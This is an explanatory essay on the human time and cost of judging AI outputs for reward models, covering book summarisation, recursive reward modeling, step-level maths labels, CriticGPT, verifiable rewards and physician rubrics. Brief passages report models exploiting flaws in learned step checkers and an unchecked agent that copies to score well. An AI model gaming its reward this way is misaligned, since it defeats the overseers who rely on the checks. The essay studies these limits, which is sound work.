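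In 2017, contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips. Comparing two summaries of a passage from a novel took 1.8 minutes in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). Experienced programmers needed about 50 minutes to review one piece of code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Experts needed days to grade research papers by AI agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

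The table shows the cost of 5,000 judgements of each kind, assuming that a research paper takes two eight-hour days to judge. The lower rate is the US minimum wage, as in the 2017 estimate, and the higher rate is an assumed one for an expert.

| What the judge assesses | Time per judgement | Time for 5,000 | Dollars at 7.25 an hour | Dollars at 100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clips of a game or robot | 4 seconds | 5.6 hours | 40 | 560 |
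| Two summaries of a passage | 1.8 minutes | 150 hours | 1,090 | 15,000 |
| A piece of code | 50 minutes | 4,170 hours | 30,200 | 417,000 |
| A summary of an unfamiliar novel | 12 hours | 60,000 hours | 435,000 | 6 million |
| A research paper | 16 hours | 80,000 hours | 580,000 | 8 million |

Some labelling is cheaper than either rate. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported on outsourced workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. At $2 an hour, the 60,000 hours of reading would cost only $120,000. But few people can review machine learning research, however much they are paid, whereas most can recognise an abusive passage.

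The labels for one Atari game cost about 36 dollars in 2017. A thousand times as much, about 36,000 dollars, would pay an expert for 360 hours at 100 dollars an hour. In that time the expert could make 12,000 comparisons of passages, do 432 code reviews, or judge 30 novels or 22 research papers. Twenty-two papers is far fewer than even the 500 labelled pairs that Askell and colleagues used in their tests of forum pretraining.

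### Judging a book in parts

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI split book summarisation into smaller tasks so that judges never had to read a whole book. Software cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. A version of GPT-3 summarised every passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and kept combining the results until one summary was left, usually after three rounds. Judges compared two summaries of the same input, either a passage or a group of earlier summaries.

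Judges took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and another 1.5 to compare two summaries of it. They usually compared three summaries of the same passage in pairs, so one reading served three comparisons and the average time per comparison fell from 4 minutes to about 2. Because three summaries have only six possible orders, the three answers overlap slightly and together provide at most 2.6 bits of information instead of 3.

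Reading a book and writing a summary of it took over 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks. Wu and colleagues estimate that the time people spent on about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons would have been enough to summarize at most 2,000 whole books. Splitting the task made each judgement quicker but did not reduce the number of judgements.

The researchers could also skip many of the judgements. A model trained only on the opening passages of books, and on the first step of combining their summaries, summarised whole books about as well as one trained on every part. Further training on all the parts made the largest model noticeably worse, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

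Comparisons were a better use of people's time than written examples, but only after the model had learned the basics. With a 6-billion-parameter model, 5,000 written summaries plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 written summaries, and 10,000 of each worked clearly better than 20,000 written summaries. Making a comparison took about a third as long as writing a summary.

To test the finished models, the researchers still needed people to read books. Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which comes to at least 960 hours of reading. The readers gave 6 points out of 7 to over 5% of the best model's summaries and 5 points to over 15%, but on average its summaries were much worse than human-written ones.

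Judging the parts separately probably explains some of this. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that it was for marriage. A judge at the next level, who sees the summary but not the passage, can't catch the mistake. Judges also agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, and summaries of whole books were rated lower than summaries of any of the parts. Some details are bound to be lost when a book is split up, such as a clue in a mystery that seems too trivial to mention until the last chapter.

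### Assistants for the judge

The book project is a simple case of recursive reward modeling, a more general proposal by Leike and colleagues. In their example, a developer wants to train an agent to write fantasy novels, but nobody has time to read them all. The developer first trains assistants that summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop, and assess how well the prose flows. A person then judges each novel with the assistants' help. Each assistant's task is easier than writing a novel, and each assistant also learns from a reward model trained on human judgements. The trained novel-writing agent could in turn help people judge something harder.

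The developer must then collect labels for every assistant. Suppose that comparing two novels takes 24 hours unaided and one hour with four assistants. Five thousand comparisons would take 5,000 hours instead of 120,000. If each assistant needs 5,000 labels at two minutes each, the four add 667 hours, which the developer recovers after comparing 29 pairs of novels.

Two minutes is reasonable for judging a spelling check but not a plot summary, because the judge has to know the plot. If a person reads a new novel for each of those 5,000 labels, the plot assistant alone takes 60,000 hours. Splitting the book, as Wu and colleagues did, cuts the time per label to minutes but introduces the errors just described. Recursive reward modeling therefore saves a lot of time only if each assistant's work is quick to judge or can be split into parts that are.

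The assistants must also cover every part of the evaluation. If none of them checks for originality, for example, training may produce a novel-writing agent that copies. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide up the evaluation and another could look for omissions, but people would have to train those agents too. The researchers left open whether one assistant's mistakes would grow as later agents relied on it. In the book summaries, mistakes accumulated from level to level.

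### Labelling every step

It helps to know where a long chain of reasoning first goes wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of GPT-4's solutions to hard maths problems as positive, negative or neutral. They used about 800,000 labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and released them as PRM800K. To join the main phase, labellers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

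In that phase, labellers stopped at the first mistake. A labeller who can't look up the final answer has to find a mistake before calling a solution wrong, so recording its position takes little extra time. In a wrong solution with ten steps, the position adds at most 3.3 bits of information. Step labels therefore mainly increase the information gained from each judgement.

The reward model learns to predict the chance $p_t$ that step $t$ is correct, and its score for a solution with $T$ steps is the chance that all of them are:

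$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Ten steps at 99% each give a score of 0.90. If one of them drops to 20%, the score falls to 0.18.

On 234 questions from recent maths and science exams, the reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution from 100 attempts 72.9% of the time. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right scored 63.8%, despite training on about ten times as many solutions, and choosing the most common answer scored 61.3%. The two training sets also differed in other ways, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on identical solutions, using their best reward model as a simulated judge to label them. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size.

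Lightman and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of judgements needed by choosing which solutions to label. They looked for solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. They estimate that this made labels 2.6 times as efficient, but this figure too comes from the simulated judge. The estimate is based on the slopes of two fitted lines, and the largest chosen dataset fell slightly below its line. Retraining the reward model used to choose solutions made the process unstable and brought no further gain.

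This kind of selection also depends on an answer key, because the software has to identify the wrong solutions before anyone reads them. Novels have no answer key, so the software couldn't pick out convincing but bad ones this way.

Developers have since found ways to label steps without people. *MM-PRM* (2025), which describes hand labelling as costly and hard to scale, scores a step by having a model complete the solution from that point many times. If 12 of 16 attempts reach the right answer, the step gets a score of 0.75. Some researchers instead train step checkers with formal verification tools, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). The same paper notes that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent was correct, so developers have to estimate this from how the whole task turned out. Models trained against a learned step checker may also exploit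 its flaws, according to *VeriGate* (2026), so someone still needs to check the results.

### Help with finding mistakes

An experienced reviewer with 50 minutes to check code can still miss a bug. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out problems in code that ChatGPT had written. Their human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who supplied ChatGPT's training data, and had a median of five years' experience with Python.

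Comparing two critiques of a program is difficult for someone who doesn't know what is wrong with the program. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors put subtle bugs into the code, describe them, and then compare critiques of the altered code. A contractor who has planted a bug can easily tell whether a critique finds it. Contractors agreed with one another more often when they had a description of the bug, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

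Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones over 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT made by itself. CriticGPT's critiques also included more nonexistent bugs. Contractors who edited its critiques were more thorough than contractors working alone, and they reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did.

The researchers then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated as flawless, most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor agreed 24% of the time that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison slightly favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it found a problem, and a critique may also persuade people to lower a correct rating.

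CriticGPT makes each judgement better, but doesn't reduce the number of judgements a reward model needs. It also took several months of human labelling to train. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better reviews lead to a better ChatGPT, because that would have meant collecting feedback and training again. They warn that a critic could replace some human biases with consistent biases of its own. Their code samples were also short and contained no bugs that span several files.

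### Work that a program can check

Some tasks don't need a human judge. A developer can reward a model whenever its program passes a set of tests or a proof checker accepts its proof. These verifiable rewards require no human comparisons or reward model, and a computer can give them millions of times.

Proof checkers are especially strict. A computer checks every step of a proof written in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. Someone reading a million-line proof at one line per second would need about seven weeks of full-time work, and could still miss a mistake. With Lean, people mainly have to check that the theorem's statement matches the question they wanted answered.

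Other automatic checks miss more errors. Lightman and colleagues point out that checking only the answer rewards solutions that reach the right one by wrong reasoning. People also have to write the tests or answer key, though only once per problem.

Research on AI itself is much harder to check. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper. The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and both graders clearly rejected them. The agents had given up promising ideas after small, weak tests. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Developers have released stronger models since, so the result describes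 agents of mid-2026.

The graders had spent months on the same questions, which made them unusually good judges but also hard to find. Kirgis and colleagues say that the time and expertise needed for grading limited them to two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach.

Ordinary peer review costs less per paper, but it is noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which two committees at the NeurIPS conference reviewed the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Those figures imply that the conference accepted about a quarter of submissions. Two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the actual agreement of about 75% isn't much better. A developer who used such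 decisions as labels would pay for hours of expert reading and still get a weak signal.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Kirgis and colleagues describe a similar contrast. In other evaluations, agents beat human experts at tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, but the agents in their own study produced two rejected papers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan all worked on that study and cite it as evidence, so their essay is more an interpretation than an independent result. The time needed to judge open-ended work is one plausible cause of the gap. A model can practise on millions of checkable problems, whereas the 80,000 hours in the table would cover feedback on only 5,000 research papers. But open-ended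 tasks also tend to be longer and vaguer, and models might find them harder even with unlimited feedback.

### Hired judges in 2026

AI laboratories still pay large numbers of people to judge answers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations. For each conversation, a contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several possible answers, which is much more work than clicking on the better of two clips. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

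Reliable totals for what laboratories spent on human data in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and the number of workers gives only a rough idea. According to an internal document seen by Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, the contractors on OpenAI's projects could number more than 10,000. If 10,000 people each worked ten hours a week, their pay would come to about 38 million dollars a year at the US minimum wage and 520 million at 100 dollars an hour. Any estimate depends mostly on how many of them are experts.

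Some of these contractors have lost their jobs for letting AI do the work. One told Cox that this happens "all the time". Mercor, which supplies such workers, said that its contracts forbid this and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. The laboratory then pays for human judgement but gets a model's, and doesn't know which labels are affected.

A trainer who had worked for several AI companies described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Deliberate errors do more damage than careless ones. If honest judges err 16% of the time, as the earlier calculation for summaries suggested, and one judge in twenty always picks the answer they think is worse, each label provides about a fifth less information.

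Catching such workers takes more human time. OpenAI's projects use contractors to review other contractors. The reviewers are told not to rely on AI detection tools, because the tools make too many mistakes, and they look for signs such as repetitive wording and work finished very quickly. The problem is probably worst for expensive tasks. A contractor saves more time by handing a chatbot a 50-minute review than a five-second choice, and a second expert may need another 50 minutes to check the review.

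The ban is in tension with the finding that CriticGPT made contractors' reviews more thorough. But McAleese and colleagues knew where the AI was helping and could measure its effect. Their contractors also often deleted some of CriticGPT's comments, whereas someone who secretly pastes in a chatbot's answer may not have read it.

### Making expert judgements go further

The costs in the table apply when an expert judges each piece of work separately. An expert could instead list what a good answer needs, and a model could then use the list to judge any number of answers. If that works, the price of one expert judgement matters much less.

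HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, does this on a large scale. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 different criteria, or about ten per conversation. A criterion can add up to 10 points or subtract points for harmful advice, and a grader built on GPT-4.1 applies the criteria, according to the news site TechRound.

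HealthBench uses rubrics to test models, but developers can also use rubrics as rewards in training. Suppose a physician takes an hour to write a rubric and ten minutes to judge an answer directly. The rubric saves time if it is used to grade more than six answers. At 100 dollars an hour, 5,000 rubrics would cost 500,000 dollars. If a model used each rubric to grade 1,000 answers during training, each of the five million judgements would cost ten cents in physician time, plus the cost of running the grader. Physicians would need over 800,000 hours to judge the same answers directly.

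A rubric may also improve each judgement, because the grader has to check for specific things, such as whether the answer sends someone with chest pain to hospital. But most HealthBench criteria are specific to a single conversation, so a new conversation needs a new list. HealthBench also has 34 more widely applicable criteria, which several physicians checked. These cover critical behaviours, such as emergency referrals, across 3,671 of the conversations.

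Research is harder to grade with a rubric because nobody can list in advance what an original finding should contain. A general AI reviewer would not need such a list. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues used several AI reviewers, including one that cost 60 dollars per review, far less than two days of an expert's time. The AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but mixed fatal objections with minor ones. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could lead to quick progress through reinforcement learning.

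Their study does not yet show whether the reviewers were reliable. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. One of the external AI reviewers also recommended accepting early drafts. To measure a reviewer's accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, experts would need to grade around 100 papers of varied quality, which would take 1,600 hours at 16 hours per paper. That is one fiftieth of the time needed to grade 5,000 papers, and a developer could then use the reviewer on any number of papers.

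Once an agent started training against the reviewer, the measurement would go out of date, as the early labels for Pong did, and experts would have to grade fresh samples. The amount of expert time a reviewer saves therefore depends on how long it stays accurate between checks, and neither HealthBench nor the two rejected papers can show how long that is.
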